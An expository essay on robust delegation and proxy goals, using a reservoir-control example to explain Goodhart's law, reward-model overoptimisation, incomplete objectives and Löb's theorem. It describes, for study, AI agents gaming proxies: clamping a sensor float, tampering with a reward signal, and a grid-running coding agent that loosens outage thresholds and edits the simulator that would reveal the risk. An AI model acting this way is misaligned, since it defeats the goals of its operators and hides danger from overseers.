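# Specifying a trusted successor: proxy goals and self-referential trust in AI systems

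## What does it mean to specify a successor that can be trusted?

Robust delegation is the problem of getting an agent more capable than oneself to serve one's goals reliably. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gave the problem this name. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align AI systems with human interests, and most writing on the subject comes from that field. The problem is older than computers, and the paper compares it with royal succession and with setting up an organisation that should keep to its purpose over time.

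The *predecessor* is the agent, human or AI, that designs, trains or approves another agent, the *successor*. (Demski and Garrabrant call the predecessor the "initial agent".) A successor can also be a later or modified version of the predecessor itself. The *intended goal* is what the predecessor wants, even if it can't write that goal down. A *proxy* is a measurable or stated objective that stands in for the intended goal.

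Suppose a program runs a reservoir. It controls a pump that brings water in and a gate that lets water out, and it should store as much water as it can without letting any over the wall. It can measure the water level only through a sensor, so the operators gave it the rule that the sensor reading must stay under 30 metres. Preventing overflow is the intended goal, and the rule about the reading is the proxy. The program can also write software, and it can now hand the pump and gate to a replacement that forecasts rain better and compares far more pumping schedules.

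A proxy can fail even when no one is trying to game it. At the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri, on 14 December 2005, faulty and badly placed sensors failed to register that the upper reservoir was full. According to the *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History*, the last pump kept running until water had poured over the top for six to seven minutes, by which time the overflow had undermined the parapet wall, scoured the embankment below it and caused the dam to fail completely. Rogers and Watkins put the reservoir's contents at 1.5 billion gallons.

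A predecessor that is thinking of handing over needs to know whether the successor has the right goal and whether its reasoning will serve that goal. A replacement with the wrong goal could reason flawlessly and hold the reading at 29 metres while water runs over the wall. Another could have the right goal but wrongly conclude that the gate drains the reservoir in an hour when it takes three. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make much the same distinction between how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has and how to specify good goals formally. They add a third question, how to make sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes, on the assumption that they will make some.

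### Three forms, and how far they are one

Demski and Garrabrant describe three forms of the problem. In the first, a human builds an AI system and wants it to help with the human's goals; this is the AI alignment problem. In the second, the tiling agents problem, an agent wants to be sure that its future selves will keep helping with its goals. (A property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no reason to remove it from its later self or its successors, so it repeats like tiles on a floor.) The third form is a harder version of the second, in which an AI system has to build something more intelligent than itself that is still trustworthy and helpful. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, a web version of the same text, calls this stable self-improvement. At the reservoir, the operators faced the first form when they wrote the program. The program faces the second whenever it leaves a decision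 to tomorrow's version of itself, and the third if it writes the replacement.

Demski and Garrabrant draw these distinctions but then withdraw most of them. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it acts on, so its future self is one more piece of the environment that its present actions shape. Standard theories of rational choice, they point out, instead treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but never appears in the game as an object. These theories assume the player is there at every turn and treat anything the player builds as part of the game. This gives the agent's future self a special status that an embedded agent's future self lacks. Suppose the reservoir program overwrites its own files tonight. Or suppose it installs the same new files on a second computer, connects that computer to the gate and switches itself off. In both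 cases the same code is running the same gate by morning, so it would be strange to need a different theory for each.

That seems right as a claim about what kind of task this is, but it doesn't follow that the three forms are equally hard. The best reasons for doubt come from Demski and Garrabrant's own work. They say that an agent that builds another agent, rather than just relying on its future self, more directly faces *value loading*, the job of getting the goal into the new agent in the first place. The reservoir program can copy its goal file byte for byte, but its operators started with only a wish, which they turned into a rule about a sensor. According to *seeking collaborators*, a project description for work on tiling, researchers might therefore entirely solve the case of an AI that trusts an AI with fixed values and still learn little about when a human can trust an AI.

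*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes kinds of trust by who trusts whom. It defines trust relative to a specified set of possible modifications: one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to make any of those modifications to the other when it has the chance. When one AI system trusts another, the benefit is that good properties persist. For a human to trust an AI system, somebody must first work out which properties are good. An AI system that trusts humans will let them change it or shut it down, a disposition known as corrigibility. For agents in general, trust in one's later self is a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent.

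The definition refers to what the trusting agent believes, so an agent can trust by mistake. If the reservoir program were certain that the sensor never fails, it would see nothing to fix in a replacement that cares only about the reading. Robust delegation therefore requires the predecessor to have grounds for its trust, as well as no wish to interfere. It must be able to obtain those grounds despite being less capable than the successor.

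### Why the predecessor cannot look up the answer

An agent that builds a smarter successor must approve it without knowing its particular future actions. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if the parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move next could play at least as well by making those moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than they are.

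A reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by executing its program with pencil and paper. That is true, and it shows that the principle is about limited time and computing power. Running the program by hand would take centuries, while the reservoir program has only until the storm arrives.

Writing out the successor's responses in advance is no better. If the sensor gives one of 100 possible readings every hour, there are 100²⁴, or 10⁴⁸, possible sequences of readings in a single day, and a complete list needs an entry for each. The successor has to deal only with the sequence that occurs. Not having to plan for every sequence is a large part of why anybody delegates, and a predecessor that requires the full list loses that benefit.

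People often manage without such lists. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone driving to a new city plans the route beforehand but not each turn of the wheel. The driver leaves those details to their later self, who will be able to see the traffic, and relies on the general knowledge that this later self can steer, wants to arrive and will be watching the road. Justified trust of this kind, based on general facts about how an agent decides, is called *Vingean reflection*. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes the same kind of trust in Deep Blue's programmers. They could not foresee the machine's moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and that gave them good reason to believe that the search was aimed at winning and was effective.

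Engineers often settle for testing. In a common arrangement, an AI system proposes a change to its own code or prompts, and an automated gate, such as a test suite, accepts or rejects it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analyse this arrangement in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They write $J(p)$ for the true worth of a program $p$, which may be uncomputable, and count a candidate $q$ as an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. An ideal gate would always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else. They prove that no gate can do this for every pair of programs, even if it can make random choices and is allowed to err up to a third of the time. A gate that tests for a bounded time and chooses from a finite list can meet these requirements, but only for the score its test measures. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers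 $J$.

Many readers would probably conclude, with some reason, that this is less bad for the predecessor than it sounds, since a gate that rejects everything never approves a bad successor. The theorem excludes gates that make no mistakes in either direction, and Moser and colleagues describe the version for a single gate as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result on what programs can decide about other programs. A cautious predecessor can stay safe by turning down some good successors, but it still needs a method that lets it approve one worth having.

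### Proof and expected utility

Tests cover only the cases someone has run, so to cover actions nobody has listed, the predecessor needs to establish a statement about every action the successor might take. Formal logic is the best-understood tool for establishing such statements. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they study proofs because these seem to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

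A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. It can describe what computer programs do, including programs that search for proofs.

A *proof* in such a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it, but finding one may be very hard.

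A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including both "opening the gate is safe" and "opening the gate is unsafe", so its proofs give no protection to an agent that acts on them.

*Soundness* is the stronger property that everything the theory proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if the reservoir program's theory included the axiom "the sensor is always right", it might contain no contradiction and still prove, by valid steps, that an overflowing reservoir is safe.

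The other standard model of a rational agent uses probabilities. The agent gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, for how good the outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose that holding the water brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.99 and an overflow, worth −2,000, with probability 0.01. Holding the water then has an expected utility of 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, so an expected-utility maximiser releases water instead, for a guaranteed gain of 4.

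In its textbook form, this model fits the Vingean principle badly because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the assumption with a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real reasoner might know exactly how the contraption works and still be unable to work out where the ball will come out, while a logically omniscient reasoner with the same knowledge always could. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, for an omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally therefore amounts to knowing which particular optimal policy that self will follow, so the model leaves out the ignorance that makes trust necessary.

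### Where the reservoir program gets stuck

Suppose first that the program gives the replacement the rule about the reading and rewards it for storing water. The old program compares twenty ordinary pumping schedules a day, and in all of them the sensor reading matches the water level. The replacement compares ten million, and one of these might draw the water down around the sensor while it piles up against the far wall, or let silt build up until the sensor sticks. Such a schedule breaks no rule and stores more water than any schedule that keeps the reading accurate, so it ranks highest. This can happen even if the replacement is neither malicious nor mistaken about anything. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the intended goal once an agent optimises it.

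Now suppose that the operators have somehow solved that problem and have a statement, Safe(*a*), that is true exactly when action *a* sends no water over the wall. The old program acts only when it has proved Safe(*a*), and the replacement, which finds proofs much faster, follows the same rule in the same theory. Before it hands over, the old program wants to prove:

> For every action *a*, if the replacement takes *a*, then Safe(*a*).

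The old program can prove from the replacement's design that if the replacement takes *a*, then the replacement has found a proof of Safe(*a*). It must still be able to infer "Safe(*a*) is true" from "there is a proof of Safe(*a*)", for every *a*, without seeing the proofs. Given a particular proof, the old program could check the lines and accept the conclusion, but then it would be supervising every action and would have delegated very little. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) identifies the same difficulty, which is that the first agent has to affirm in advance the correctness of any such judgement that the second might make.

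Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, blocks the natural argument for the missing step. Soares and Fallenstein spell out that argument from the old program's point of view: the successor reasons much as I do, my own reasoning is sound, and so the successor's reasoning is sound too. The theorem implies that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The old program therefore can't establish that its own reasoning is sound, let alone its successor's, even if both are in fact sound.

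## Why does a goal that looks right go wrong when a stronger agent pursues it?

The replacement at the reservoir could defeat the operators' rule just by comparing more pumping schedules than the old program did. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains how the measure fails or how strongly it has to be optimised before it does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. They set in at different levels of *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly an agent selects outcomes for a high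 proxy score. One way to measure this pressure is to count the candidates the agent searches.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from plain measurement error. Suppose the old program can't try schedules out on the real reservoir, so it scores each one in a rough simulator:

$$M = G + X$$

Here $G$ is the schedule's true worth, $X$ is the simulator's error and $M$ is the score. A schedule with a very high score is probably good, but the simulator's error has probably also raised its score. Picking the highest-scoring schedule therefore selects for both true worth and upward error.

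Let $G$ and $X$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their sum then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on average. Because $G$ and $X$ have the same distribution and only their sum is known, the best estimate of $G$ is half the score, or about 2.3.

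| Schedules compared | Best score | Expected worth of that schedule | Worth of the truly best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The worth rises with every row, but the score rises faster, so a predecessor who took the scores at face value would be more and more disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it, and it is present from the first comparison. It seems a stretch to call it a failure when ten million candidates still give a better result than a thousand. With a noisier simulator, searching more candidates helps less, but it still helps. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of any score is real, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules scores about 10 but is worth about 1.

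*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when the search reaches situations unlike any in which someone has checked the proxy against the goal. The schedule that piles water against the far wall is an example, since the sensor is accurate only while the surface is nearly flat, as it is at ordinary pumping rates. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the range people observed, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Or the relationship between proxy and goal may change past some point, as it does for a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

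Extremal Goodhart may have no effect at low optimization pressure and then appear abruptly. None of the old program's twenty schedules comes near the boundary, so we can infer little from its safe record about what happens beyond it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate.

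In *causal* Goodhart, the agent's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Suppose a gauge measures the water level by the position of a float. A program that clamps the float in place can hold the reading at 29 metres while the water keeps rising. This can happen even if the reading had always matched the water level and the operators had measured that relationship exactly. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal is doing the same thing. Since one action is enough, the size of the search matters less here than what the agent can control, such as a motor that moves the float.

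*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. Suppose the operators buy the replacement from a power company that wants water released whenever electricity prices are high, and the company knows they will choose the program with the best simulator score. The company can write many programs and submit only those that serve its interest and happen to score higher because of the simulator's errors. The operators then pick the top scorer and get a program that suits the company. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this, even weak selection by the other agent can determine the result of the operators' choice. The risk therefore depends on how strongly the other agent selects and how well it understands the measure. In robust delegation, the other agent may be the successor itself.

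### When more search stops helping

The worked example came out well partly because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. An error of ten standard deviations or more occurs about once in 10²³ draws. Large errors are far more common in some other distributions. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws and one above 100 once in a million. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

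If a schedule scores 20 and its worth and error are both standard normal, by far the likeliest explanation is that each contributed 10, because a normal distribution makes one very extreme value much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. If the error has the $1/x^3$ tail instead, an error of 20 has a 1 in 8,000 chance, which makes it more likely than any explanation that involves an outstanding schedule. The score is then almost entirely error and carries almost no information about the schedule.

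*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this in theorems about what happens as an agent raises the score a candidate must reach. Both theorems below assume that the error is independent of the goal and that the goal has a finite average.

- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential (the normal distribution qualifies) and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value of the candidates that pass grows without limit.
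- If the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the goal's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of $t$ at threshold $t$, the expected goal value falls back to the average over all candidates. The whole search has then gained nothing.

Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome catastrophic, but the mathematics doesn't support a word that strong. When the error is independent of the goal, selecting by score can't make the average goal value lower than picking at random would, because a candidate with a higher goal value always has at least as good a chance of passing the score cutoff. But it can make the average lower than a more modest search would.

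El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They track the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks. In the worked example above, this correlation is 0.71 over all schedules and about 0.25 among the top thousandth. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation goes to zero and further search is useless, and *strong* when it turns negative and further search does harm. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal rises to a plateau as selection tightens. If the error follows a power law, such as the $1/x^3$ case, the goal rises, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

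The drop happens because a power-law error that exceeds some value $x$ exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to $x$. A poor schedule needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so when it passes, it tends to pass by more. The highest scores among the schedules that pass therefore belong disproportionately to the worse ones.

A heavy tail on the goal has the opposite effect. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang modeled both quantities with power laws and gave the goal the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approached 1. If a few schedules are far better than the rest, an extremely high score probably belongs to one of them.

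Selecting for high scores can serve the goal worse than picking at random only if the error depends on the goal, but this can happen even when every error is normally distributed. Suppose half of all schedules pump gently and are worth +1, while the other half pump hard, strain the embankment and are worth −1. The simulator's errors average zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 1 for gentle schedules and 3 for hard ones, because the simulator models violent flows poorly. The average worth of all schedules is 0. It is about +0.4 among schedules that score above 0, 0 among those that score above 2, and about −0.95 among those that score above 4, because 97% of that last group pump hard.

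El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting harder on a proxy can make the outcome for the true goal arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so checking either figure would reveal no problem. But the error's tail thickens as the goal's value falls, and stricter selection then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity.

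Kwa and colleagues give a gentler example in a footnote. The goal is standard normal, and the proxy's error is normal where the goal lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. As selection gets stronger, the average goal value should approach 1, not 0 as they state. Inside that band, candidates near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, and as the threshold rises they come to dominate the selection. With either limit, the goal stops improving even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. The reassuring theorem therefore depends heavily on its independence assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a formalisation without that assumption.

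This kind of dependence arises easily when a system changes the people or things it acts on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The designers' measure underestimated this drift, but it still correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest measured score achieved a real satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate achieved 56,539. They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about practice.

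### Measurements on reward models

Researchers can look for these effects in language models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want. Developers usually add a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's choices have moved from the original model's, hoping to keep the language model where the reward model is accurate.

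Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that distance grows. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both scores. One method of optimising was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With enough optimisation the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

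$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$, which sets the early gain, and $\beta$, which sets how fast the gain decays. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the other method's curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers takes $d$ only to about 2.4. Larger proxy models reached higher peaks.

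These curves measure a model's agreement with another model, which is quite different from human judgement, and they come from systems several generations old. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They expected that later models might be able to, and warned that the curves might then no longer hold.

Kwa and colleagues found that the KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent the decline when the error is heavy-tailed. With the $1/x^3$ tail used earlier, the error exceeds one million once in 10¹⁸ answers. If a model instead produces such an answer once in every 100,000, its average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, some 600 times less than that of keeping the better of two answers. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though the extra reward is all error and almost every answer is exactly as good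 as before. With light-tailed error, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in average reward.

They then examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings were also consistent with light tails, except for one ambiguous plot. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but a model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

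If a reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, the true score should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent, because an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavier tails than the open ones. If the error isn't independent, checking a reward model for heavy tails, which is fairly easy, isn't enough to show that it is safe to optimise.

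### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy measured without error can still fail if it leaves out something its designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility rises with each of $L$ features of the world but who can tell the robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another.

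Their example is a content recommendation platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four features, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers reward only a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, which makes utility 16 and the proxy 2. As the system steadily shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it reaches a point where all four features equal 5 and utility is at its maximum of 20. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy has risen throughout, but utility has fallen to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

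Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version of this. If the process converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could trade a little more of that feature for something the proxy rewards. The harm depends on how low the omitted features can go. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded region, and that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. That region is bounded in a simple case whose main conditions are diminishing returns on each feature and costs that don't diminish.

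At the reservoir, if the proxy rewards stored water and omits wear on the pump, a strong enough replacement would run the pump until it broke for even a little more storage. The loss is limited if the omitted thing is cheap to replace. The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and the optimisation runs to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up better off if the robot holds the omitted features constant, or if it wastes nothing while the world changes slowly and the person keeps revising the proxy. They point out that these revisions require the robot not to obstruct them.

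### How much would a predecessor have to convey?

If omissions are the problem, the predecessor could try to describe its goal more completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how complete the description must be, measured in bits of information about what the designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first has an *uninformed policy*, so it acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there. The best average result of such a policy is called the *contemporary value*, $V_0$, because it is roughly what the designer has before deploying any AI. The second agent knows the world perfectly but optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. The best average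 result for such an agent is the *primordial value*, $\bar V$, which may be far lower than $V_0$ because a capable agent will rearrange the world to suit its arbitrary objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two values.

The bound concerns the *mutual information* between the true reward function $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. To keep a fully informed agent at or above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

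$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The KL term compares two coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The standard deviation of the results behind $\bar V$ is $\bar\sigma$, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. If each safe outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer has to identify about a million of them before the agent can expect to be able to reach one.

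With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible totals by supposing that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome, then multiplying by millions or billions. For the KL term to reach a single terabyte at this threshold, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{13}}$. This may not be absurd if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, since nearly all such records are noise. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on how finely one divides outcomes and on whether the designer must deal with each separately.

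The main theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one flood is bad learns nothing about the next. It also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is a problem and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that the bound stays large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all. If attainability varied independently within a group of a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the million in the bound would shrink to less than 2. Real outcomes presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, but the theorem doesn't establish where.

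Other assumptions fit the reservoir better: the designer fixes the objective in advance, the objective depends only on outcomes, and the agent knows how its environment works. A replacement that judges schedules by the final reading and knows the pump, the gate and the sensor in detail comes close to meeting them. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case, a coding agent that runs a power grid and whose reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator that would have revealed the risk. The premise that ignorant behaviour is harmless fits the reservoir badly. It holds for a robot that falls over, but the pump at Taum Sauk caused a disaster just by staying on.

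The same work contains a more hopeful theorem, which its authors call *Goldilocks' Law*. It replaces the agent that maximises the proxy outright with one that chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies so as to maximise

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to $P_0$ and a large one lets it chase the proxy. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that budget and some positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than $V_0$, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't always equally good in the real environment. (*Quantilizers*, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted set of actions, limit pressure in a related way.)

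Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation pressure exist, but it does not identify them. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can determine in advance the level of pressure at which a proxy fails, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They add that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its stated objective, because data, computing power and model capacity are finite. The successor's real aim therefore differs from the intended goal through both training error and specification error. Both points seem sound. Their further claim, that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, is harder to establish, because the theorems' results depend on the kind of error and nobody has characterised the errors of a general-purpose system.

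### The mild cases, and the Bayesian correction

There is a decent case that Goodhart effects are usually mild. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. By their rule of thumb, a proxy that has a 0.995 correlation with the goal stays informative until selection is stricter than about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Despite their concern, Marklund and colleagues write that most known examples of reward hacking (an agent exploiting a flaw in its reward) are benign, and that designers can typically patch a flaw once they have found it.

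How reassuring this is depends on how strong the searching agent is. Patching works when somebody notices the flaw in time and the damage is reversible, which has mostly been true of weak agents in games and simulations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimates are much less favorable when the error is thick-tailed and the goal is bounded. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, it is unwise to be more selective than the top half or so, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A predecessor that has only seen the proxy work well under weak optimization can't easily tell which of these situations it is in.

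A predecessor that knows how its proxy errs can correct for the error. Demski and Garrabrant say of the regressional case that one can "just use Bayes", which means combining the score with one's prior beliefs about goal and error and acting on the resulting estimate. In the worked example, this means halving every score. The predecessor then expects 2.3 from the highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules and gets 2.3 on average, so it is no longer systematically disappointed, but it still chooses the same schedule.

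The correction changes the decision when errors differ between candidates. In the example of the gentle and hard schedules, a predecessor that knows the two error sizes will calculate that a schedule scoring 4 has an 88% chance of being a hard one and an expected worth of about −0.76. Expected worth is highest, at about +0.59, for a schedule scoring 1.25. Any higher score is more likely to be the simulator's mistake, so this predecessor would turn down the top scorers even without an outside limit on its search.

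All of that depends on a prior that includes the truth. Suppose the predecessor believes that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for every schedule. It will conclude from a score of 4, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the schedule is gentle and worth +1, when the correct estimate is −0.76. If its prior gives larger errors a probability of exactly zero, more data won't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by how well the data fit, and the result is still zero. A successor that searches ten million schedules is likely to find kinds of schedule and error for which the predecessor had no hypothesis.

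## Why can an agent not prove that its successor reasons soundly?

Even with a perfect statement of the goal, the reservoir program still needs to know that, for every *a*, if there is a proof of Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*) is true. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of this step, even though it looks trivial because we expect a good theory to prove only true statements.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano Arithmetic or any consistent theory that extends it, and write □X for "T proves X". Since T can describe programs that check proofs, □X is itself a statement in T's language. With an arrow for "if … then", Löb's theorem is:

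> If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

So T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only for those X that it proves anyway. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows this yet. If T could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if T proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the false hypothesis itself.

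The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so logicians use code numbers. They give every formula a number, including formulas with a blank where a number can go. Consider this formula, with the same number going into both blanks:

> If T proves the sentence you get by writing the number __ into formula number __, then X.

Suppose this formula is number 5,000. Writing 5,000 into its blanks gives a sentence about the result of writing 5,000 into formula number 5,000. That result is the sentence itself. This sentence, L, amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then X", and T can prove that L is equivalent to □L → X.

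The proof also uses three facts about provability:

- *Necessitation*: if T proves X, then T proves □X. T can reproduce the check that a computer would make of the proof.
- *Distribution*: T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. Anyone who has both proofs can join them and add one line.
- *Inner necessitation*: T proves □X → □□X. This is necessitation again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

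Now suppose that T proves □X → X.

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → X). Necessitation puts a box around this whole statement, and using distribution twice gives □L → (□□L → □X).
2. Inner necessitation gives □L → □□L. Together with step 1, this gives □L → □X, so a proof of L would guarantee a proof of X.
3. The assumption □X → X takes this one step further, to □L → X.
4. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T has just proved L.
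5. By necessitation, T proves □L. Step 3 then gives X.

The first two steps work for any X, even a false one. Step 3 introduces the assumption that proofs of X can be trusted, and the remaining steps follow automatically.

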